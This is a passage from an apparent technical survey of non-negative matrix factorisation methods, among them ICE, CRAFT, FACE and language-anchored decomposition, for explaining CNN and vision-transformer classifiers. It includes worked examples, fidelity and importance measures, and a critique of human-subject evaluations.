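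*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses the same factorisation to explain a whole class. Its method, ICE, computes a separate NMF for each class, using only that class's training images. For ResNet-50, 1,000 images of dogs give a table with 49,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Because most rows describe some piece of a dog, directions that recur often, such as those for an eye or an ear, can become parts. For new images, ICE keeps W fixed and computes only the coefficients.

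To show a part to a user, ICE averages the part's coefficients over the grid and picks the images with the highest averages. It rescales each heat map from 0 to 1 and highlights the area above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because only two steps follow it in ResNet-50: global average pooling, which averages each channel over the grid, and one linear layer. Each part therefore has a fixed weight in each class's score.

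### Crops instead of positions

*CRAFT* moves the averaging to before the factorisation:

1. Collect images that the classifier assigns to a class, whether or not it is right.
2. Cut random crops from them and enlarge each crop to the size of a normal input.
3. Run every crop through the network up to the chosen layer and average each channel over the grid, which gives one row of A per crop.
4. Factorise A into 25 parts.
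5. For a new image, find the coefficients by non-negative least squares.

An earlier method, ACE, used image segments instead of crops and filled the area around each segment with a uniform value. This filling could affect the activations. Crops need no filling, and many classifiers are already trained on enlarged crops. ACE also assigned each segment to a single cluster, while NMF can represent a crop as a combination of several parts.

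For the class "chain saw", the most important parts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. As a check, *CRAFT* repeated the extraction on a ResNet-50 with random weights, where the leading parts mainly grouped crops by colour. This is good evidence that the engine and blade parts depend on what the network has learned, but weaker evidence for vegetation, which colour alone might pick out.

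Averaging over the grid leaves CRAFT with one coefficient per part for a whole crop or image, and no column to fold into a heat map. It recovers the location by asking how each coefficient would change if the activations changed slightly. Let S be the parts with non-zero coefficients, and let W_S contain only those rows of W. The non-negative least squares solution for them is

u_S = aW_Sᵀ(W_SW_Sᵀ)⁻¹

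A small enough change in a normally leaves S unchanged. The coefficients outside S then stay at zero, and the matrix that multiplies a contains the derivatives of the coefficients in S. For (2, 5, 3) and the two parts of the small example, the first coefficient changes by ⅔, ⅓ and −⅓ for each unit of change in the three channels. For (0, 1, 3), the first coefficient is zero and stays zero under small changes. CRAFT computes such derivatives from the optimality conditions, without differentiating through the solver's iterations, and then uses the chain rule to get the derivatives with respect to the pixels.

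One way to draw the heat map is Grad-CAM, which weights each channel by its average derivative, adds the weighted channels at every position and replaces negative sums with zero. In the 2 × 2 example, the average activation vector is (0.75, 1.75, 1) and both parts have non-zero coefficients. Weighting the channels by ⅔, ⅓ and −⅓ gives 2 and 1 in the top row and zeros below, the same map as position-by-position factorisation. The maps agree because the parts reconstruct the vector at every position exactly. With real activations they will differ, but both measure how much of the part each position's vector contains.

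### Grass at the top, grass at the bottom

*CRAFT* also argues for crops on the grounds that ICE finds parts tied to a location, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. The paper reports no experiment to support this claim, which does not follow from how ICE builds its table.

Each row of that table holds one activation per channel and no coordinates. *Deep Feature Factorization* points out that shuffling the rows therefore does not affect the factorisation. In the small example, the vector (2, 2, 0) has the coefficients (2, 0) wherever it occurs in the image. Two patches of grass can end up in different parts only if the network gives them different activations.

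This can happen for reasons unrelated to coordinates. Grass at the bottom of a photograph is usually closer to the camera, while grass at the top may be a smooth green strip next to trees. A late layer's activations also depend on a wide area around each patch. When DFF factorised photographs of motorbikes at rank three, two of the parts were the upper and lower halves of the wheels. The activations probably reflected what surrounds each half, such as a mudguard or the road. CRAFT's crops can differ in the same ways.

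Position can also enter the activations through zero padding, the border of zeros that lets a convolutional layer apply its detectors at the edge of an image. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) trained the classifier VGG with and without padding on two tasks that depend on location, and it did much better with padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, confirmed that padding leads networks to encode position and that networks without it do not. Some channels may therefore respond differently near the top and bottom of an image, but neither result shows that the effect is strong enough to split a part in ICE.

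CRAFT's averaging would not remove such a signal. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that networks can encode absolute position in the choice of channels, which survives global average pooling. In CRAFT, cropping removes the original location, because crops from the top and bottom of an image both fill the whole input.

The objection does apply to methods that treat an entire layer as one long vector, which *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) distinguishes from methods that work on single positions. Such a vector has a separate entry for every channel at every position, so grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom occupy different entries.

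### Splitting a part at an earlier layer

Some parts are hard to name because their crops seem to have little in common. *CRAFT* attributes this to neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's late layers to give all images of a class nearly the same activations. The classifier only has to separate the classes, so it can merge features that a person would distinguish.

The remedy is to factorise again at an earlier layer, where the features are still separate. CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the unclear part (200 out of 2,000) and runs NMF on their activations at that layer to get sub-parts. The user can repeat the procedure on any sub-part that is still unclear. Starting from the images of a single class is already a step of this kind, since it selects images by the network's output and factorises their activations at an earlier layer.

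The stacked factorisations of Trigeorgis and colleagues include a matrix that records how much of each small part a larger part contains, but the recursion has no such matrix. Its two layers have different channels, and only the crops connect the layers, so a sub-part is not a piece of the original vector. A sub-part may also represent something that only accompanies the original part. For example, if the crops with the most parachute fabric also show sky, sky can appear among the sub-parts of the fabric. However, volunteers usually judged that a crop fitted its sub-part better than it fitted the original part.

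### Pixels and layers in one factorisation

The recursion visits one layer at a time. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, factorised several layers together, along with the images themselves. Let D hold the pixel values and A₁, …, A_L the activations of L layers, each table with one row per image. All of them share the same coefficients:

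D ≈ UP and Aₗ ≈ UWₗ for every layer l

The method uses multiplicative updates to minimise the sum of squared errors plus penalties on large entries. Apart from the penalties, this is ordinary NMF on one table with the pixels and all the layers side by side. Each part has a row of pixels in P and a row of units in every Wₗ.

Many of the 20 parts found in a ResNet-18's activations on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 matched recognisable groups of classes. One had its highest coefficients for mountains, castles and bridges, and another for willows, maples, pines and oaks. Others were less clear, such as one for telephones, cockroaches and cups. The rows of Wₗ for different parts overlapped less in deeper layers, which suggests that the network separates these groups step by step.

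Every pixel has its own column here, so the factorisation records position, unlike in ICE. The pixel row for mountains, castles and bridges had blue at the top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. It describes the average layout of such pictures, not the outline of a castle in any one of them. Saini and Papalexakis nevertheless used these rows as masks over single photographs. For the trees, the most active pixels lay in the right half of the image, and the mask hid the left half of a willow.

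Including the pixels also makes it harder to attribute a part to the network, because photographs with similar colours could share a part even if the network treated them differently. A second version left out the pixels and used a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and tested on CIFAR-100. One part still grouped willows, maples, oaks and palms, and another combined girls and boys with snails, spiders and crabs.

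### Layer, rank, images and crops

The parts depend on several choices that the user makes before the factorisation, of which the choice of layer has the broadest effect. Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, and late ones to objects and their parts. In DFF's tests with VGG-19, the match with hand-labelled parts differed clearly between blocks of layers, but deeper layers within a block did not always match better. The network matters too, since ResNet-101 matched the labels clearly worse than the VGG networks did.

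The best rank in those tests was between three and five, but the labels partly determined this. At higher ranks a leg could divide into ankle and thigh, which the labels did not distinguish, so the score fell even though the parts made sense. For ICE, Zhang and colleagues tried ranks from 5 to 50 for a whole class. They note that NMF finds a new set of parts each time the rank rises, whereas PCA keeps its components and adds another. With NMF, a user who names ten parts and then asks for fifteen has to name all fifteen from scratch.

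Even at a fixed rank, another run may find different parts. *CRAFT* acknowledges that its solution is not guaranteed to be unique, and points to the low variance between its runs. That variance is in how much the class score changed when parts were removed or added, so it doesn't show whether the runs found the same parts.

The choice of images limits what the parts can represent. CRAFT's best-known example is a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet-50 classifies as a shovel. The explanation gives two main parts, "dirt" and "ski pants", the latter from photographs of people clearing snow. But all 25 parts came from images that the network had classified as shovels. The solver could only express what the network detected in the astronaut's legs through those parts or leave it in the residual. "Ski pants" may therefore be only the closest available description of what the network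 detected.

For CRAFT, the user also chooses the size of the crops. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) cuts 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 × 64 pixels from each 224 × 224 image and enlarges them, so 100 images per model give 1,600 rows. If every position in a crop is a sum of parts, the average over those positions is a sum of the same parts. But larger crops contain more things at once. A position that shows only grass may have one non-zero coefficient, while a crop with grass, a dog and a fence has at least three. Larger crops therefore leave U with fewer of the zeros that help determine the parts from the data. Very small crops are also a problem, because they show the network blurred details without their surroundings.

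The user can also change the input to the factorisation or its objective. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests factorising gradients instead of activations to find groups that would change the network's behaviour. *FACE* (2025) still factorises activations but adds a term to the objective that penalises differences between the classifier's predictions on the original and rebuilt activations.

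### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each by a vector called a token. It usually adds a class token that summarises the whole image. Tokens normally have both positive and negative entries, so plain NMF cannot fit them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that making the activations non-negative first may distort their structure.

The usual replacement is semi-NMF. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* uses semi-NMF for vision transformers and plain NMF for ResNets, and both factorise a matrix with one row per crop. For the transformers, each row is the class token, so there is no need to average over a grid.

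The change to semi-NMF affects what a part means, because semi-NMF parts can cancel one another. Comparing a ResNet with a transformer therefore also involves comparing two kinds of factorisation. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adds a penalty on the sum of the coefficients so that each example uses few parts, but those parts can still subtract.

A heat map requires the patch tokens instead of the class token. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024) drops the class token, stacks the patch tokens as DFF stacks positions, and labels each position with the part that has the largest coefficient there. It still uses plain NMF and assumes that the features are non-negative, which a user would have to check for each model. The earlier question about grass applies more strongly here, because vision transformers normally add a location code to every patch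 at the input, so identical patches of grass at the top and bottom of an image start out with different vectors.

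## From parts to the model's output

A list of parts describes what a network detected in an image, but not how much each part contributed to the class score. For one common type of classifier, an analyst can calculate each contribution exactly.

### Splitting a logit

In ResNet-50, the linear layer after global average pooling multiplies each channel's average by a weight and adds a constant, called the bias. Let v hold the weights for one class and b its bias. Every activation vector is the sum of its reconstruction and its residual, and both averaging and multiplying by v preserve sums. Zhang and colleagues could therefore write the logit in ICE as

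logit = Σₖ ūₖ (wₖ · v) + r̄ · v + b

Here ūₖ is the average coefficient of part k over the grid, and r̄ is the average residual. The inner product wₖ · v is the part's weight for the class.

Suppose that two parts have average coefficients of 3 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and −0.5, that the residual contributes 0.2, and that the bias is 0.1. The logit is then

3 · 0.8 + 1 · (−0.5) + 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.2

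The first part raises the class score by 2.4. The second part can only add to the activations, but it lowers the score by 0.5 because the entries of v can be negative.

A part's weight is the same for every image, but its contribution also depends on its coefficient in each image. Contributions are safer for comparing parts, because doubling a part and halving its coefficients doubles its weight without changing its contribution.

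Class probabilities depend on the differences between logits, so a positive contribution to a class's logit does not always make that class more probable. If a part has a weight of 0.8 for "husky" and 0.9 for "wolf", more of it raises the husky logit but makes "husky" less likely relative to "wolf". To explain why the classifier ranked one class above another, the analyst can replace v with the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

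### Derivatives along a part

If several nonlinear layers follow the chosen layer, a part no longer has a single weight. Zhang and colleagues then use a directional derivative, which measures how the score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction of the part. Let h(a) be the class score that the remaining layers compute from an activation vector a. For a very small ε, the derivative is

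[h(a + εwₖ) − h(a − εwₖ)] / 2ε

They average this over the activations of images related to the class. The measure comes from TCAV, a 2018 method by Kim and colleagues in which users supply example images of a concept. When the last layer is linear, the measure equals wₖ · v at every point, so it agrees with the exact split.

The derivative of the score with respect to a part's coefficient can mislead, because it describes only small changes. Suppose the score rises with the coefficient until the coefficient reaches 1 and then stays level. For an image with a coefficient of 3, the derivative is zero, although removing the part would lower the score. Averaging the derivative over images can also hide a part that raises the score in some images and lowers it in others. According to *CRAFT*, the gradients of neural networks are also noisy, and the noise grows with the number of layers between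 the part and the output.

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, point out that linear explanations also cope badly with nonlinear relationships and with features that depend on each other. They keep ICE's parts but replace the weighted sum with a decision tree, a series of if-then conditions that can represent a part that matters only when another is present. However, the tree is a separate model trained to imitate the network, so its rules may differ from the network's computation. At ICE's usual layer, the logit is linear, so the weighted sum is already exact apart from the residual.

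### Total Sobol indices

CRAFT measures importance by making large changes to the coefficients instead of tiny ones. It multiplies each coefficient uₖ by a random number mₖ between 0 and 1, called a mask, and rebuilds the activations from the weakened parts. The remaining layers then compute an output Y. After many such trials, the total Sobol index of part k, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis, is

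Sₖ = E[Var(Y | all masks except mₖ)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance in the output from varying mₖ alone while the other masks stay fixed, averaged over all settings of those masks. The denominator is the total variance of the output.

Take an output that requires two parts at once, Y = m₁m₂, with masks drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If m₂ is fixed, Y is uniform between 0 and m₂, with a variance of m₂²/12. The average of m₂² is ⅓, so the numerator is 1/36. The total variance is 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144, which gives

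S₁ = (1/36) / (7/144) = 4/7

By symmetry S₂ is also 4/7, and the two indices sum to 8/7. Each part accounts for 3/7 of the variance on its own, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 1/7. The sum exceeds 1 because both total indices include the interaction.

A full breakdown for CRAFT's 25 parts would have more than 33 million terms, one for every subset of parts. CRAFT instead estimates each total index directly from pairs of trials that differ in a single mask. The numerator of the index is half the average squared difference between the two outputs in each pair.

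For a linear last layer, a part's index is its squared contribution to the logit, cₖ², divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. The contributions of 2.4 and −0.5 in the earlier example give indices of 0.96 and 0.04. Squaring removes the sign, so a user who sees only the indices cannot tell that the second part counts against the class.

The indices also leave out the residual, because CRAFT masks and rebuilds only UW. They rank the parts against one another, so they would not show if most of the score came from something the parts missed. Independent masks also create combinations that may never occur in real images, such as a dog's head at full strength with almost no fur, and the network may not respond to these activations as it normally does.

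### From a part to its pixels

CRAFT's heat maps require the derivative of each coefficient with respect to the activations. CRAFT obtains it by implicit differentiation, which starts from the optimality conditions of the non-negative least squares problem. For an activation vector a and fixed parts W, these are

uWWᵀ − aWᵀ − μ = 0 and uₖμₖ = 0 for every k

where neither u nor μ has a negative entry. They match the conditions given earlier for W, with μₖ as the derivative of half the squared error with respect to uₖ.

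If a changes by a small amount da, the solution must change by some du and dμ that keep both equations true:

du WWᵀ − da Wᵀ − dμ = 0 and μₖduₖ + uₖdμₖ = 0

These equations are linear in du and dμ, so a standard solver can find both.

In the earlier example with parts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the vector (0, 1, 3) has coefficients u = (0, 2) and μ = (1, 0). The second equation gives du₁ = 0 for the first part, so that part's coefficient stays at zero. It gives dμ₂ = 0 for the second part, and the first equation then gives du₂ = (da₂ + da₃)/2. A unit increase in the second or third channel therefore raises the second coefficient by a half.

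The derivative does not exist when uₖ and μₖ are both zero. This happens for the first part when the activation vector is (0, 2, 2). Raising the middle channel would give that part a positive coefficient, but lowering it would leave the coefficient at zero. With real activations, uₖ and μₖ are unlikely to both be exactly zero.

Scikit-learn, the software library that many analysts use for NMF, does not return μ, so CRAFT obtains it by running ADMM from scikit-learn's factors. It then carries the derivatives back to the pixels once for each of the 25 parts. This takes much less computation than a separate forward calculation for each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image.

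Users can also make the heat map without derivatives, by covering patches of the image, solving for the coefficients again and recording how far each coefficient falls. Either way, the heat map shows only where the network detected the part. To find out whether the part helped the class, users still need the contributions or the Sobol indices.

### How well the parts preserve predictions

Because UW has the same shape as the original activations, an analyst can pass it through the remaining layers and compare the result with the network's normal output. Zhang and colleagues define two measures of fidelity. The first is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same. The second is the relative error in the score,

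Σᵢ |F(i) − F̂(i)| / Σᵢ |F(i)|

where F(i) is the original score for image i and F̂(i) is the score after reconstruction. (They add a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) In the earlier example, leaving out the residual lowers the logit from 2.2 to 2.0, a relative error of 9%, although the predicted class may well stay the same.

The tests used two ResNet-50 networks, one for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one for the 200 bird species of the CUB dataset. PCA preserved the output best on both measures, NMF was a close second, and clustering was worst. The gap between PCA and NMF widened as the number of parts grew.

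This order is expected because PCA fits best at any rank and also stores an average activation, while clustering allows each activation vector only one prototype. The case for NMF over PCA therefore depends on whether people understand NMF's parts better, not on fidelity.

With 30 or more parts, replacing the activations with their NMF or PCA reconstructions lowered classification accuracy by 2–5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that where an exact explanation is essential, one could accept this loss and use the approximation as the classifier, which the explanation would then match perfectly.

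*CRAFT* tested the importance scores instead. Its insertion test starts with no parts, adds them in order of importance and records how quickly the class's logit rises. Its deletion test removes them in the same order and records how quickly the logit falls. The experiment used a version of ResNet-50 and five samples of 100,000 images. Ranking the parts by Sobol indices gave steeper curves than ranking them by TCAV scores for NMF, PCA and ICA.

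Steeper curves show that one ranking of a given set of parts is better than another, but they don't show that the parts are the right ones. The test also suits Sobol indices better than derivatives, because it removes parts, as the masks do, while a derivative measures the effect of a slight change. Even so, Sobol indices do not always give the best order. If three parts contribute 2.4, −1.5 and 1.0 to a logit, inserting them by Sobol index gives successive logits of 2.4, 0.9 and 1.9. Inserting them by signed contribution gives 2.4, 3.4 and 1.9.

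### Good reconstructions that miss the decision

The main objection to these explanations is that NMF is fitted to rebuild the activations, so its parts may not be what the classifier uses. For example, with the earlier parts (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the best coefficients for the activation vector (2.1, 4.9, 3.1) are (2, 3). These rebuild (2, 5, 3) and leave a residual of (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The squared error is less than 0.1% of the vector's squared length. But if the class weights are (10, −10, 10), both parts add nothing to the class score, and the whole score of 3 comes from the residual.

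*FACE* makes this argument and offers evidence that the problem occurs in practice. It took images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from 25 parts and passed them through the final layer. For the class "train", CRAFT's reconstructions kept the right label for only 40% of the images. For "English springer", a breed of dog, CRAFT and ICE preserved the label but changed the probabilities considerably.

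Its remedy is to add the classifier's predictions to the objective:

½‖A − UW‖² + λ KL(p‖q)

Here p contains the class probabilities for the original activations, and q contains those for the rebuilt ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplicative updates no longer apply, because the penalty depends on the classifier. FACE instead takes gradient steps and sets negative entries to zero after each step.

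The penalty reduced the divergence in all six combinations of network and dataset, by varying amounts. On ImageNet, the divergence for ResNet-34 was 0.220, compared with 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network, it was 0.221, compared with 0.400 for CRAFT and 0.469 for ICE. However, with the penalty, the parts usually fit the activations less closely than ICE's did.

*FACE* also cites Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total difference between the two sets of probabilities to √(2 · KL). At a divergence of 0.220, this limit is 0.66, so the probability of a class could still be off by 0.33 on average. The limit is too loose to establish that the predictions hardly change.

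FACE also did better at insertion and deletion. The FACE evaluation tracks accuracy instead of the logit, and its deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster. On ten ImageNet classes with ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.969 for insertion and 0.891 for deletion, compared with 0.932 and 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.908 and 0.484 for ICE. The advantage in deletion was much smaller on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with four classes, where FACE scored 0.635 and CRAFT scored 0.604.

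These results show that classifier-aware parts carry more of the information that determines the prediction, but not that each part matches a feature the network uses. Since each factorisation covers a single class, one part could capture most of what pushes the score towards that class. Removing that part would then immediately reduce accuracy, whether or not anyone could recognise what it represented.

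The examples in *FACE* are inconclusive. CRAFT ranked a rabbit's head first, while FACE ranked the fur on its body first. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT selected the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other facial features. *FACE* treats the less intuitive results as closer to the network's reasoning, but they could also be artefacts of the penalty. The paper acknowledges that nobody had tested whether people understand the new parts.

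The strength of the penalty, λ, also needs tuning for each dataset. The experiments used λ = 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and λ = 10⁵ for CelebA. On ImageNet and COCO, values above about 1,000 made the insertion and deletion scores much worse.

### Fixing the coefficients with language

Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, bring in outside information in another way. Their method, language-anchored decomposition, decides what the parts should mean before computing them:

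1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, proposes 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. Filters remove the name of the class and near-duplicates.
2. The program draws a small red circle at one position of the image after another. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, compares each circled image with every phrase.
3. These scores become the coefficients U. The program keeps them fixed and finds the non-negative parts W that best rebuild the classifier's activations.
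4. For a new image, the program keeps W fixed and finds the coefficients by non-negative least squares.

With U fixed, the parts no longer depend on the starting point, and each has a name from the beginning. Akash and colleagues compared the method with its predecessors using ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes and ResNet-50 on 364 scene types from the Places365 dataset. Agreement is the share of predictions that stay the same after reconstruction.

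| Dataset | Method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Language-anchored | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| Places365 | Language-anchored | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| Places365 | FACE | 0.994 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| Places365 | CRAFT | 0.947 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
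| Places365 | ICE | 0.995 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The new method did best on insertion and FACE did best on deletion. The agreement column shows that the failure on "train" was far from typical, since ordinary NMF preserved between 94.7% and 99.7% of predictions across hundreds of classes. FACE's penalty does not always prevent such failures. On MobileNetV3-Large, a compact network, FACE preserved only 85.6% of predictions and CRAFT 83.9%, compared with 99.9% for the language-anchored method.

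To test whether the phrases matter, Akash and colleagues let the program learn the coefficients as well, which turns the method back into ordinary NMF. Agreement stayed at 1.000, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language leads the factorisation to parts that affect the classifier's output. However, the comparison removes the phrases and frees the coefficients at the same time. Shuffling the CLIP scores while keeping the coefficients fixed would show which change was responsible.

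A higher deletion score also may not always be better. If a network's decision depends on many overlapping clues, removing a few should have little effect, so even an accurate set of parts would receive a low score.

The experiments with different numbers of parts support *FACE*'s objection. Going from 10 to 50 parts increased the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.953, while the error in reconstructing the activations rose slightly, from 1.477 to 1.543. Reconstruction error was therefore a poor guide to how much the parts mattered for the prediction.

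The names are less reliable than the method's design suggests. Step 4 does not use CLIP, so a coefficient in a new image measures the presence of a vector that the program fitted to a phrase, not of what the phrase describes. In the electric guitar examples, "maple neck" picked out the neck in every photograph. But in photographs of skin lesions, the named parts mostly lay on the edge of the lesion and the skin around it, rather than in the interior that dermatologists examine. The deletion score for the lesion photographs was only 0.418, though still higher than for CRAFT and FACE. In photographs of the retina, where signs of disease occupy small areas, the score reached 0.954.

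The method also gives each named part a percentage, which is the part's share of the reconstruction, not of the class score. In the earlier example with class weights (10, −10, 10), both parts would receive large percentages even though neither affects the logit. With a linear last layer, the method could instead report each part's exact contribution to the class score.

Vision transformers remain difficult. On ViT-B/16, the rebuilt patch tokens preserved 98% of predictions, but the deletion score was only 0.02. The classifier uses the class token, which Akash and colleagues left untouched, so removing parts from the other tokens hardly affected the output. The high agreement has the same cause, so it is weak evidence about the parts. The heat maps were also diffuse, with the one for "large ears" covering an elephant's whole head.

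### Explaining doubt instead of the prediction

Parts can also help explain outputs other than class scores. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) use them to find out what makes a classifier unsure. They run the network several times on each image, switching off randomly chosen units each time, and average the predicted probabilities. The entropy of this average, −Σ p log₂ p, measures the total uncertainty. It is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all classes are equally likely.

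Total uncertainty has two components. If one run gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each class, which has an entropy of 1, while each run alone has an entropy of 0.47. Roberts and colleagues attribute this 0.47 to ambiguity in the image (aleatoric uncertainty) and the remaining 0.53, which comes from disagreement between runs, to the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

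They then divide the images into two groups, certain and uncertain, and compute a separate NMF for each. The Sobol indices measure how much each part affects the probability that an image belongs to the uncertain group. In one example, a dog-breed classifier labelled a white wolf as a Samoyed, a white, fluffy dog. The explanation of the prediction pointed to a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the explanation of the uncertainty pointed to a wolf's head, fur and legs.

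Roberts and colleagues tested whether such parts help decide which images the classifier should decline to label. In each of 20 runs, 40% of the 1,000 images came from outside the classifier's known classes. Combining the uncertainty score with the most active part gave better accuracy on the images it still labelled than uncertainty alone. The part alone worked better than uncertainty alone at medium rejection rates but worse at high ones.

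Another test was to filter out blurred and noisy images while keeping clear images of unfamiliar classes, which would be useful for further training. On a scale where 100 is best, the coefficients of the noise-related parts scored 88.4 on average, their Sobol importances 86.1 and total uncertainty 79.9. The comparison gave the parts an advantage, because a classifier trained to recognise noisy patches had first identified the relevant ones, in place of a person inspecting them. The uncertainty scores used no such classifier.

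The simple coefficients also performed better than the importances derived from them. Roberts and colleagues suspect this is because masking a part of an already highly uncertain image barely changes the uncertainty. The Sobol index would then divide one small variance by another, making it a poor measure for the images the method is meant to explain.

They also applied the method to BERT, after adding a ReLU to its last embedding layer and training it to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Among the biographies that BERT labelled "physician", the most important part for the uncertain group had a correlation of 0.3 with gender. This part responded to female pronouns, but also to terms such as "co-founder" and "sleep medicine specialist".

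Removing this part from the reconstruction changed some predictions, many of them for professors and chiropractors whom BERT had mistaken for physicians. A measure of gender bias across all occupations improved by 0.0027, whereas correcting every false "physician" label would have improved it by 0.0069. Unlike a correlation, the intervention is direct evidence that the part affected the output. It does not isolate the effect of gender, because removing the part also removed anything else it represented.

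## Tests of the explanations with people

PCA scores slightly higher than NMF on fidelity, so the case for NMF depends on how people respond to its parts. Some experiments test whether people see a common theme in the images that represent a part, and others test whether the parts help people predict what the classifier will do.

### Matching a region to a part

Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw an image with one highlighted region, next to five parts from the same class, each shown as five example images. The participant had to choose the part that matched the region. There were five practice images and 15 test images, and random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

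Each person saw parts from only one method and one network, which made nine groups of about 17 people. The methods were NMF, PCA and k-means clustering of the activations, which stood in for ACE. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA | NMF against clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4 | 66.3 | 37.8 | p = 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6 | 44.8 | 40.0 | p = 0.019 |
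| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1 | 78.6 | 57.0 | p = 1.00 |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings, with p below 0.001 each time, but it beat clustering only on Inception-V3. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's parts are at least as interpretable as clusters. Groups of 17 are too small to establish that, because the tests could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction. On two of the three tests, people recognised the prototypes from clustering about as well as NMF's parts. Adding parts together, as NMF does, may therefore help to rebuild the activations without making the parts easier to recognise.

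Participants also described each part in one or two words, and Zhang and colleagues used word vectors to measure how similar the descriptions were. The methods differed significantly only on the birds, where NMF and clustering both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59. Ratings of the explanations differed significantly in only one of twelve comparisons (four ratings in three settings), in which clustering received the highest rating.

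Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On Inception-V3, people who saw PCA components were more confident than those who saw NMF parts (76.0% against 69.3% on average), but fewer of their answers were correct (40.0% against 62.6%).

The test showed each part at its clearest, because every highlighted image came from the 10% of test images with the highest coefficients for that part. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for this, since nobody can match a "tail" part to a photograph without a tail. But an explanation of an ordinary image also includes parts with middling coefficients, and the experiment does not show whether people would recognise those.

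Zhang and colleagues also excluded everyone who scored below 20%, which raises the averages. If everyone in a group guessed on 15 questions, about 40% would be excluded and the rest would average 27%. PCA's 37.8% is therefore closer to what guessing would produce than it looks. The exclusion probably raised PCA's average more than NMF's, because more people are likely to guess when the parts are hard to understand, so it does not explain NMF's lead.

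*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports a similar gap in a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues, which compared word vectors from SVD with word vectors from a non-negative method. In a test of how well people could interpret the individual dimensions, precision was 92.33% for the non-negative vectors and 46.33% for SVD. The two performed about equally well at predicting human behaviour and brain signals. Because the non-negative method also favours sparsity, the result does not show how much each property contributed.

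### Finding the odd one out

*CRAFT* used simpler tests to check whether splitting a part at an earlier layer makes it more coherent. Of the 73 volunteers, 36 worked in machine learning and were recruited through the research team's laboratory and company. The other 37 had no expertise in the field.

In the first test, volunteers saw five crops from one class, four from the same part and one from a different part, and had to find the odd one out. Each volunteer did this 15 times with original parts and 15 times with sub-parts. The experts' accuracy rose from 70.2% for parts to 74.8% for sub-parts, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The lay volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043), which would not be significant after correcting for two comparisons. Both groups did far better than the 20% expected from guessing, so the evidence that the parts are coherent is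 much stronger than the evidence that splitting them makes them more coherent.

In the other test, volunteers saw a crop that belonged to both a part and one of its sub-parts, and chose which of the two groups of images it fitted better. Experts chose the sub-part 76.1% of the time and lay volunteers 75.0%, with p below 0.001 for both. This result is less informative than the p-values suggest, because a sub-part is a narrower group that contains the crop, and almost any sensible way of dividing the images, even by colour, would tend to group the crop with more similar images. The test did not compare these sub-parts with sub-groups made without the network's earlier layer.

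### Parts compared with single neurons

More recent work compares NMF parts with the network's own units. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues collected 16,835 responses from 481 people in three experiments. They wanted to test superposition, the idea that a network represents more patterns than it has units, so that a single unit responds to several unrelated patterns. If this is right, a part that combines many units could be easier to recognise than any one of them.

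They chose 80 units from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and found a matching part for every unit:

1. They collected the 300 images that activated the unit most strongly.
2. They used CRAFT to factorise the activations of the unit's layer for these images into ten parts.
3. They kept the part that was most often the strongest across the 300 images.

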